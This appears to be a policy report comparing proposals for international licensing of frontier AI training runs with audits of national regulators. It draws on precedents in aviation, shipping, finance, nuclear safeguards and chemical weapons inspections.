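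ControlAI's brief proposes the strictest licences of the plans that stay within national law. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A data centre would need one if it can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which takes only about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre just below that limit would have to run at full speed for over three years to train a model that needs a licence. A third licence would cover companies that build applications on a licensed model, and the regulator would grant it automatically if they add no significant capability. Some bans would apply even below the thresholds, including one on AI systems that improve other AI systems. All of these powers would belong to national regulators, which ControlAI would create by giving the existing AI safety institutes legal authority.

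National regulators would also run the licensing scheme under the group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, though that plan sounds more international. It begins with national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international institutions, mainly to stop rivalry between states from undoing those laws, and ends with research into AI that people can control. One early reader of the plan argued that a computing provider or developer might hesitate to shut down a model in an emergency because it would lose money, and wanted the regulator to control the shutdown instead.

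Two other proposals give an international body more power without making it a general licensing authority. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a treaty with audits of models, security and company governance above a computing threshold. National bodies would supply the examiners, but an international network of national safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, sorts AI by risk. Developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build systems that threaten humanity until adequate safeguards existed.

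### A licence from Washington and Beijing

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. It lets anyone train a model with up to 10²² operations, requires permission between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans training above 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect, because many of these are freely available and nobody can recall them.

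Trager and colleagues offered 10²⁴ operations as an example of where licensing might begin. This draft instead licenses models only up to that threshold and forbids anything larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train its V3 model, and xAI used far more for Grok 4, so the draft would license only models well behind the frontier.

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day, under a director-general whom the United States and China appoint together. It would review planned training runs, monitor them and order a pause if it found worrying abilities in a model. Each run would also need written permission from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must both be at the training site. Either could refuse or demand changes. A French developer would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, while France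 would have no vote unless it joined the Executive Council, the governing body on which the two powers sit. The reasoning is that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

Two further sets of rules are meant to stop developers from evading the limits. The first would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. A developer could use 16 hidden H100s to reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

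The second concerns research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, nearly half of what Grok 4 used. A fixed limit would therefore let developers approach today's frontier within a few years. To prevent this, the draft restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and inspectors may approve only runs that use techniques on an official whitelist. The agency's authority would therefore extend beyond training runs to what scientists may study and publish.

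The consequences of a breach are equally severe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would give a state five days to respond to an inquiry about its conduct. The Executive Council could then impose closer monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. Member states could also act themselves on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, in an extreme case with cyberattacks or military force. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as aimed at superintelligence, so a company that carelessly exceeded 10²⁴ operations could expose its country to measures meant for a far graver offence. Force would be lawful only in an emergency or after other means had failed.

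*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a simpler way to control access to chips. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities and control it directly. It would not have to search for illegal runs there, and it could stop a project by cutting off its access. Because this would give one organisation enormous power, the plan would let states collectively shut the facilities down.

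### What 2026 has added

In the most relevant new international proposal, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training computation, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. Earlier arms-control and environmental treaties offer little guidance, since none of those Finke surveyed set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify when developers can safely go further. The organisation would influence what all developers could do without having to rule on each one's plans.

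States could leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a frontier data centre in about that time and the members would need to respond. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months, during which the others could make sure the departing state was not keeping the means to build superintelligence.

In the United States, the debate in 2026 has focused more on domestic oversight. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asks for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the plan, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, would become the main evaluator of frontier models, and federal law would adopt the main provisions of several state laws and then override state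 law. In 2023, OpenAI wanted an international authority to inspect such systems eventually, though it expected individual countries to act first.

A blueprint from ARI, an American advocacy group, relies on confidential disclosure to the federal government. If that failed to prevent a serious threat, officials could ask a court to halt a model's development or use. The government would have to persuade a judge to stop the developer, whereas a licensing authority could stop it by not granting a license.

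### An example: one training run, from notice to decision

Suppose that Canada has joined the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, and that a developer in Montreal wants to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ operations. The agreement prohibits the run without any need for an examination, because it is 100 times over the limit. The technical body can make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and some other uses, but this model does not qualify. The developer reduces the planned run to 6 × 10²³ operations, which would take 500 H100 chips about two weeks.

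Before training starts, the Canadian government reports the plan to the technical body, including all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the number of operations. The body's staff read the data at the data centre under supervision, and what they open is logged. The developer wants to leave out a newspaper archive that it obtained under a confidentiality agreement. But the body can refuse the run if its staff cannot see enough of the data, so the developer persuades the publisher to let them read the archive.

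An American and a Chinese inspector then compare the code with the whitelist and find a method for choosing training examples that isn't on it. The developer could ask the technical body to add the method, but either government could veto the change. The developer instead goes back to an older method and accepts a slightly worse model. Both inspectors sign, and training begins.

On the ninth day, the technical body tests a saved copy of the half-trained model and finds it unexpectedly good at discovering security flaws in software. The body orders a pause, which can last until it considers the training run safe. After three more weeks of tests, the body lets the developer finish.

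The developer needs no second licence to release the model, because the draft's licensing rules cover only training, but Bengio wants developers to prove safety again before deployment. The training rules also set no deadline for the inspectors, do not require them to explain a refusal and give the developer no appeal. The inspectors in this case were reasonable, but if one had left without signing, the developer would have had 500 idle chips and could have complained only to its own government.

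An agency limited to inspection could receive the same notice, read the same code and discover the same ability on the ninth day. It would send its findings to the Canadian regulator in Ottawa, which would decide whether to stop the run. If the regulator did nothing, training would finish five days later.

### Few developers, and few people who can examine them

The usual argument for regulating developers directly is that there are few frontier developers. Belfield thinks international oversight can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford frontier training. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agency could get to know ten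 developers well and would not have to audit the laws of nearly 200 countries to reach them.

But having few developers also makes certifying states easier. If most of them are in the United States and China, two competent domestic regulators could oversee nearly all of frontier AI, and only two of the IAIO's audits would matter greatly. ARI limits its blueprint to "a handful" of developers and concludes that the US government should oversee them. The small number of developers shows that direct inspection is practical, but not that it is better than certifying states.

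The number of developers an agency would oversee also depends on the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their draft would ban new models of that size and require developers to get permission for runs as small as a hundredth of it, with two inspectors on site for each run. These restrictions might reduce demand for new models, but an agency with such a low threshold could not assume it would deal with only ten well-known companies.

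The scarcity of expertise is a better reason for an international body. The inspectors in Montreal had to recognise an unapproved method in somebody else's code, and few people could do that. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. One agency could bring together examiners whom dozens of regulators would otherwise compete to hire.

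An international agency would have to recruit its experts from the same small pool as domestic regulators. Each expert who left a domestic regulator for the agency would weaken the body with the legal power to act on inspectors' reports. This would matter less under direct licensing, because the agency could act on its own findings. Belfield suggests that national safety institutes could specialise, with one studying, for example, the inner workings of models and another their biological risks. This would share scarce knowledge without a new inspectorate, as long as the institutes trusted each other's results.

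### One standard, and one set of mistakes

A single examiner could hold every developer to the same standard, whereas rules now differ between jurisdictions. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that California's law applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations on a model. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵, so a developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ would face the EU's extra duties but not California's law. Uniform rules would also spare developers from preparing slightly different evidence for a dozen governments. The IAIO would narrow these differences by setting a minimum standard, but each certified state could still interpret it differently.

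The drawback is that every country relying on the agency would share its mistakes. If its test for biological risks missed a dangerous ability, they would all miss it. With several regulators, one might try something different and warn the others. This matters more for AI than for a mature technology, because nobody yet knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would let the director-general tighten a threshold immediately, for 30 days, if delay posed a security risk. That would help correct a mistake, but only after somebody had noticed it.

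### Would a government go easy on its own champion?

A domestic regulator may be reluctant to stop a national champion, a company whose success the government treats as the country's own. Frontier developers bring investment and military advantages, and a delay at home could let a foreign rival take the lead. An IAIO auditor might notice that a regulator never refuses anyone, but would find it hard to show that a particular approval was a favour. Inspectors who do not work for that government have less reason to overlook a developer's failings.

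Recent events in the United States complicate this argument, because they suggest that the government is not set on protecting its leading AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. In June, according to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

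This is only one case, though, and the administration used export law against one company rather than a general safety rule. Third Way complains of "whiplash" in American policy and warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. A government with the discretion to punish one developer can also favour another. The episode is evidence against the claim that governments always protect their leading firms, but it also strengthens the case for an examiner further from national politics.

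International examiners may be no less political than national ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Chinese inspector could block an American training run to slow down a competitor, and an American inspector could do the same to a Chinese run. International licensing would replace favouritism towards domestic firms with a temptation to obstruct foreign ones. Inspection alone is less open to this abuse, because a hostile inspector can write an unfair report but cannot stop the run, and other experts can check the evidence.

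A licensing authority could reduce the problem by employing neutral staff who must meet deadlines and explain their decisions. But the United States and China would have to accept that officials neither of them controls could stop their most valuable companies.

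## What audits of states have achieved in aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), both UN agencies, audit how states regulate aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates states' defences against money laundering. Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) on these three bodies and argue that their success makes a similar regime for AI more plausible. National authorities also run their own checks, which often have harsher consequences for a failing state than the international audit does.

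| Scheme | What the examiners look at | Result | Who acts on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | A state's aviation regulator | A published percentage score | Other states, if they choose |
| US rating of foreign regulators | The regulator of any country whose airlines serve the United States | Category 1 or 2 | The US government |
| IMO audit | How a state carries out its duties under shipping treaties | A list of findings, with no score | Mainly the audited state itself |
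| Port inspection | A foreign ship | A list of defects | The port authority, which can detain the ship |
| FATF evaluation | A state's laws, and what they achieve | 51 separate ratings | Banks and other states |

### How ICAO scores a regulator

ICAO's auditors assess whether a state can supervise aviation safety. They look for eight "critical elements", including a basic aviation law, qualified inspectors, a working licensing system and a way to get safety problems fixed. They work through a long list of standard questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, as the South African law firm Deneys explains.

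Some countries that once struggled now score highly. An ICAO mission in April 2026 gave South Africa a preliminary 95.12%, the eighth-best result in the world. *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. This rise suggests that the audits give governments a target to work towards. It is less clear how much safer Nigerian flights became, because officials know the questions in advance and can prepare.

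Every question counts equally, so a state could score well despite a serious gap in one area. ICAO therefore has a separate finding, the "significant safety concern", for cases where a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. This finding is also a judgement about the regulator, and according to ICAO's *USOAP Results* it does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or aircraft is deficient. ICAO sends a mission to check once it has enough evidence that the state has solved the problem. Other countries may help the state solve it. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the regulator's staff on site.

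By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. However, ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records only 20 audit activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At that rate, ICAO would need more than nine years to cover all 187 states. Some published scores are old enough that the official who now helps run the programme wants to explore time limits for them. Auditors identified 2,862 problems in 2025 and closed 985.

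ICAO has also had to teach its auditors to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper. This was part of the training it gave more than 110 auditors before August 2026, when it introduced new questions about how regulators supervise airlines' own safety systems.

### The American rating and its penalty

ICAO cannot ground an airline. The strongest penalty comes from countries with large aviation markets, above all the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA assesses whether a country, not an individual airline, can meet ICAO's standards and the same eight critical elements.

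When a foreign airline applies for a permit to serve the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA about the airline's home regulator, and the FAA normally sends a team to assess it. A country that meets the standards is in Category 1. If a country falls to Category 2, its airlines can usually keep their existing American routes, under closer surveillance, but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on the country's airlines under a shared flight number. The FAA (2022) also treats the published rating as a warning to American travellers. In April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh in Category 2, along with the regulator that six small Caribbean states share.

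Thailand shows that the two systems can apply strong pressure together. In 2015 ICAO published a significant safety concern about the country, whose regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. The Thai government replaced the regulator with a new agency, which had to re-examine the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO withdrew its finding in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until 2025.

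This is good evidence that an audit with a market penalty can make a government rebuild a failing regulator, which is what the IAIO would need to do. However, the penalty applies to airlines regardless of their own standards. Between May 2021 and September 2023, Aeroméxico could not add flights to the United States because the FAA had found fault with Mexico's regulator.

### Accidents before and after the audits

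Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried far more passengers. The audits cannot explain most of this decline, because ICAO started them only in 1999. The decline was also not steady, since most years between the late 1940s and the 1990s had more than 41 accidents.

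Flying became safer for many reasons. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines, and airlines installed weather radar and devices that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Investigators published what they learned from each crash. ICAO deserves some of the credit for the common rules it wrote long before it audited anyone, but writing rules would be the less distinctive half of the IAIO's work. Trager and colleagues concede that national regulators, regional bodies and the industry account for much of the direct effect on safety.

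A better test would compare countries that ICAO audited early with similar ones that it audited later. Comparing countries' audit scores with their accident rates would not isolate the effect of the audits, because rich countries tend to have both capable regulators and newer aircraft. Even the better test might not detect an effect, since fatal crashes are so rare that most countries go years without one. The best evidence for the audits is therefore their effect on regulators, as in Thailand, and the benefit to passengers is inferred from that.

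### The Boeing 737 MAX: trusting a highly rated regulator

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The airliner had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Most foreign regulators had accepted the FAA's approval of the design with limited or no review. They had reason to do so, since the FAA was the world's most experienced aviation regulator and ICAO had scored American oversight far above the global average.

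The FAA's ICAO audit score was a poor guide to the safety of the Boeing 737 MAX. ICAO's auditors check whether a regulator has the law, staff and procedures to certify aircraft, and the FAA had all of them. But it had authorised Boeing's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, to assess it independently, partly because Boeing had spread the relevant information across different documents.

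An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own evaluations could make the same mistake. The auditors in the earlier example noticed this reliance because they examined the file on one model. Likewise, to catch the problem with the 737 MAX, ICAO would have needed to choose a recent approval, reconstruct how the FAA reached it, and bring engineers who could follow its reasoning. International inspectors who went straight to Boeing might have done no better, because they would have faced the same scattered documents.

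After the second crash, other states stopped deferring to the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU's regulator followed the next day, while the United States waited until 13 March. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020. The EU's regulator carried out its own review and took two months longer, and Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023. Other states had kept their power to act even though the home state was certified, but they had little reason to use it before the fatal crashes.

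### Shipping: audits of states, inspections of ships

The country that registers a ship, its flag state, must make sure that the ship is safe. Since 2016 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) has required all its members to be audited on how they carry out this duty and their duties as countries with ports and coastlines. Each member is audited about once every seven years. Auditors from other member states compare the country's laws and practice with the treaties it has joined, and the country then submits a plan to correct any failings. The IMO gives no overall score and publishes the full report only if the country agrees, so shippers cannot easily rank states.

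Trager and colleagues write that failing an IMO audit can have "serious and far reaching" economic consequences, because foreign ports may detain the country's ships or turn them away. But the quoted phrase comes from an IMO page about maritime security, where it describes what happens when a state neglects the security rules. The IMO itself cannot punish a state after a bad audit.

The harsher check takes place in port, where inspectors board foreign ships, examine certificates, lifeboats, engines and crew conditions, and detain a ship with dangerous defects until the owner repairs it. Regional groups of port authorities share the results. The Paris Memorandum, the group covering Europe and Canada, also ranks flag states by how often it detains their ships, which puts owners who choose lax flags at a disadvantage.

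The Paris Memorandum links ship inspections to the IMO's audits of flag states. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag state has a good detention record and has been through an IMO audit. Inspectors visit low-risk ships every two to three years instead of about once a year. This gives shipowners a reason to want their flag state audited, but it rewards the state mainly for completing the audit rather than for doing well in it.

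Port inspections have better evidence behind them than the IMO's audits. In 2008 the economists Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found that ships inspected by Swedish authorities had fewer defects at their next inspection. Comparing the same ship before and after an inspection is much easier than working out how an audit changed a country. But this success mostly supports certifying AI developers rather than states, because port inspectors examine the ship itself, just as inspectors under that design would examine a model. Port inspectors do this because they don't fully trust the flag state's certificate.

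### Finance: better laws, weak results

When the FATF evaluates a country, experts from other governments read its laws, visit its authorities and banks, and write a report. They give the country 40 ratings for technical compliance, one for each FATF recommendation, and 11 for effectiveness. The effectiveness ratings cover matters such as whether supervisors make banks control their risks, whether prosecutors convict money launderers, and whether criminals can hide behind anonymous companies. Each rating is one of four grades, and the top two count as satisfactory.

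Any one of the following results makes a country a candidate for closer review:

- unsatisfactory grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations;
- unsatisfactory grades on at least three of six core recommendations, such as the duty to report suspicious transactions;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

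A country could therefore fail 19 recommendations without setting off the first trigger. After the review, the FATF may put the country on its grey list of countries that have promised to fix their failings under closer monitoring. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. It also warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly, according to *International cooperation*, a page by the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA.

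The black list, which is for the gravest cases, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but for Myanmar it asks only for extra checks on customers and transactions.

Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's success in raising compliance from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Both figures measure technical compliance, but in the report they cite, FATF (2022) puts effectiveness at just 21%.

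| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of its regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 countries assessed | 76% | 21% |

A note to the FATF's chart suggests that the figures are averages over all the ratings. This would mean that the typical country had satisfactory grades on about three-quarters of the recommendations, not that three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws. The gap between the columns is also somewhat exaggerated, because the FATF updated the technical ratings when countries improved their laws after an evaluation but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports, some of them years old. The 2012 figure predates the evaluation round that produced the later one, so assessors probably did not apply quite the same test.

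Even so, the gap is too large to explain away. Only 10% of countries supervised banks and other firms effectively. This is the result most relevant to AI, because the IAIO would also depend on domestic regulators. About half had adequate rules on who really owns a company, but only 9% enforced them well. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest assessment of money-laundering risks within a year of the evaluators' visit, which suggests that they were preparing for it. The FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

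The FATF has responded with a new round of evaluations that gives more weight to results. The first two reports came out in December 2025, and by June 2026 the FATF had also adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF 2026). These are too few to tell whether effectiveness has improved worldwide.

### Does the grey list hurt?

The grey list puts pressure on countries through foreign banks, which may decide that payments to a listed country are too risky or too expensive to check. The list itself imposes no sanctions. Studies of its effect have had mixed results. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, that listing cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, which would be a severe penalty.

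*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) gives lower estimates and takes more care to separate the effect of the listing from the country's other problems. It compares flows with the level expected from a large set of economic conditions, and also looks for a sudden drop on the date the FATF published its decision. Inflows fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. After the FATF removed a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the loss came back, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

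Lagarda and Verastegui describe two earlier studies, one of 38 tax havens and one of 126 countries, that found little consistent effect from listing, and a third, of payment messages, that found listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. The results depend heavily on the sample and on what a researcher counts as a listing. The effects of blacklisting are no clearer. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) compared each blacklisted country with a composite of similar countries that the FATF had not listed, and found a significant fall in GDP per person in only some of the blacklisted countries. Nershi concludes that governments adopted anti-money-laundering laws mainly for political rather than economic reasons.

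A penalty can still work if governments only believe in it. By 2022 the FATF had publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 had made the changes it required and left the process. It has also been willing to list official allies of the United States, its most powerful member. According to Lawfare, the political scientist Julia Morse found that at least 18 of them had been on the grey list.

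None of this shows that criminals launder less money. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial pressure, not the amount of crime, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trends in laundering are hard to assess. There is reasonably good evidence that listing makes governments change their laws, weaker evidence that it makes them enforce those laws, and almost no evidence about its effect on laundering itself.

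### What carries over to AI

States accept outside audits, even of sensitive work such as policing banks, and a bad result can push a government to give its regulator more staff and power. The auditor doesn't need powers of its own if large markets act on its findings. Both points favour the IAIO. The FATF's experience also suggests that the IAIO should grade how well states' rules work in practice from the start, because governments will otherwise concentrate on passing laws.

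But the pressure may fall on the wrong countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from grey-listing were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Thailand needed access to other countries' airports, but the United States and China have huge home markets and can do without a foreign certificate more easily than almost any other country.

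AI also lacks settled standards. An ICAO auditor checking how a regulator licenses pilots can refer to rules tested over decades of flying. There is no agreed way to show that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, so an IAIO auditor could confirm that a regulator had required a test without knowing whether the test was any good.

A certified regulator's failures may be harder to detect in AI than in aviation. An air crash is public, leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and leads to an investigation under international rules. That is why regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days of the second accident. Some AI failures would be equally obvious, but a developer might conceal the theft of a model, and dangerous help given to one user among millions might go unnoticed. In this respect AI may be closer to money laundering, where evaluators can grade the controls but cannot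 measure how much money is laundered despite them. The compulsory incident reports that Altman and others have proposed would help, as long as developers recognise incidents when they happen.

Finally, audits would have to be much more frequent than ICAO's. A regulator that ICAO examined eight years ago probably still oversees many of the same aircraft, but an AI regulator audited that rarely might face several new generations of models between visits. Few countries have frontier developers, so the IAIO could audit those countries every year and the rest less often. Each annual audit could follow at least one model's approval from the first notice to the final decision.

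## What inspections of firms and facilities have achieved in nuclear energy, chemicals and medicine

International inspectors regularly visit nuclear plants, chemical works and drug factories, many of them owned by private companies. These visits are the nearest precedents for an agency that would inspect AI developers directly. But in nearly every case, the inspectors have the state's consent and check information that a national authority has collected, so even direct inspection has relied on the state.

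### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material, known as safeguards, begin with a government. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for the agreements that almost all countries without nuclear weapons have signed. It sets out five steps:

1. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control.
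2. The state sets up a national accounting system, which divides plants into zones and measures what enters and leaves each one. Operators keep the records for at least five years.
3. The state declares its material and the design of its plants to the IAEA. It reports each later change in stocks within 30 days of the end of the month.
4. Inspectors visit the plants, compare the state's reports with the operators' records, measure and sample the material, and install seals and cameras.
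5. The IAEA's director general reports problems to its board of 35 states. If the board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The fourth step is largely bookkeeping. For each zone, the inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plutonium store opens the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should then hold 520 kg. If inspectors find only 518.5 kg, the material unaccounted for is 1.5 kg, which might be due to theft or imprecise scales. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a plant that processes eight tonnes a year, a measurement error of 0.1% could hide the loss of that much, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

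The state can reject any inspector the IAEA proposes, although the board can step in if repeated refusals obstruct the work. It can also insist that inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises. Under the template, the IAEA must make "full use" of the national accounting system and avoid duplicating it. An IAEA inspection at a plant is therefore partly an audit of the domestic authority. An AI inspectorate on this model would need each state to keep an account of its advanced chips and large training runs, and few regulators could produce one today.

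### What inspectors find, and what they can miss

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspectors are much better at checking what a state has declared than at finding what it has hidden. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found nothing wrong with the declared material. Iraq was secretly working on a bomb at the time, partly in other buildings on the same site. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

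The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 show how much depends on this wider access. The agency applied safeguards that year for 182 states under agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of these states also had the protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the states with the protocol. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. It could reach only the same limited conclusion for 31 states without the protocol. It drew no conclusion about 15 states with little or no declared nuclear material, whose agreements follow an outdated simplified text.

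An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with a hidden data centre. It could check every chip at a declared site and still miss a training run elsewhere. Large data centres are hard to conceal because they need so much power, but this helps less if a small one is enough to train a dangerous model.

When a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a "special inspection", which may include places that routine inspections don't cover. It asked for one at two sites in North Korea in 1993, after inspectors' samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused. The IAEA's board reported the problem to the Security Council, but neither the board nor the inspectors could get access to the sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

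Iran is a more recent example. The IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Congressional Research Service). Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities later that month, and the agency has since been unable to inspect the damaged sites. In June 2026 the agency told its board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of renewed fighting, although it had recently carried out one routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors still had virtually no access in September, according to *IAEA* (Israel National News, 2026).

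War explains part of this gap. But in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain and its allies argue that Iran can arrange inspections when it sees them as in its interest, and the visit to Bushehr seems to support this. Either way, the IAEA cannot inspect a country that refuses it entry, even with decades of experience and a binding agreement.

### What the nuclear-weapon states volunteer

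The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not require them to accept IAEA inspections, but all five have volunteered for some.

IAEA inspections in nuclear-weapon states began as a concession to industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security significance", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The other four nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty later made offers of their own. Each state lists the facilities it is willing to show, and IAEA staff choose from the list.

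They select very few facilities. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly review of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation (2026) lists ten in the five countries for 2024. The last column of the table covers the states' Additional Protocols, which are weaker than most other countries'.

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Can inspectors ask to visit additional places? |
|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | No |
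| France | One fuel factory, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Yes, within limits |
| Russia | One storage site | No |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two storage sites | Yes, within limits |
| United States | One storage site | Yes, except where national security is at stake |

The IAEA inspects few facilities in nuclear-weapon states partly by choice. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff reported, on a page archived in 2012, that the United States had declared more than 265 licensed facilities eligible for safeguards, but that the IAEA was applying them at only four. The agency has little reason to use scarce inspection days to look for secret weapons production in a country that already has thousands of warheads. The weapon states can also withdraw material from safeguards, which most other countries can do only under much narrower conditions.

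France is a partial exception, because EU law requires it to admit inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, to all plants that hold civilian nuclear material. IAEA inspectors made ten visits to France in 2024.

In 2024 the IAEA inspected three facilities in total in the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, and all three had been offered voluntarily. This supports the warning by Trager and colleagues that the IAEA is a poor model for inspecting the most advanced states.

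### Chemical plants: the same duty for every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not exempt the great powers. All five nuclear-weapon states belong to it, and their private chemical companies must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States has, however, attached some limits of its own. This makes the convention a better precedent than the IAEA for inspecting American and Chinese firms.

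The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful use. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses but that can also go into weapons. A fourth group covers ordinary plants that could switch to making dangerous products, including those that made more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

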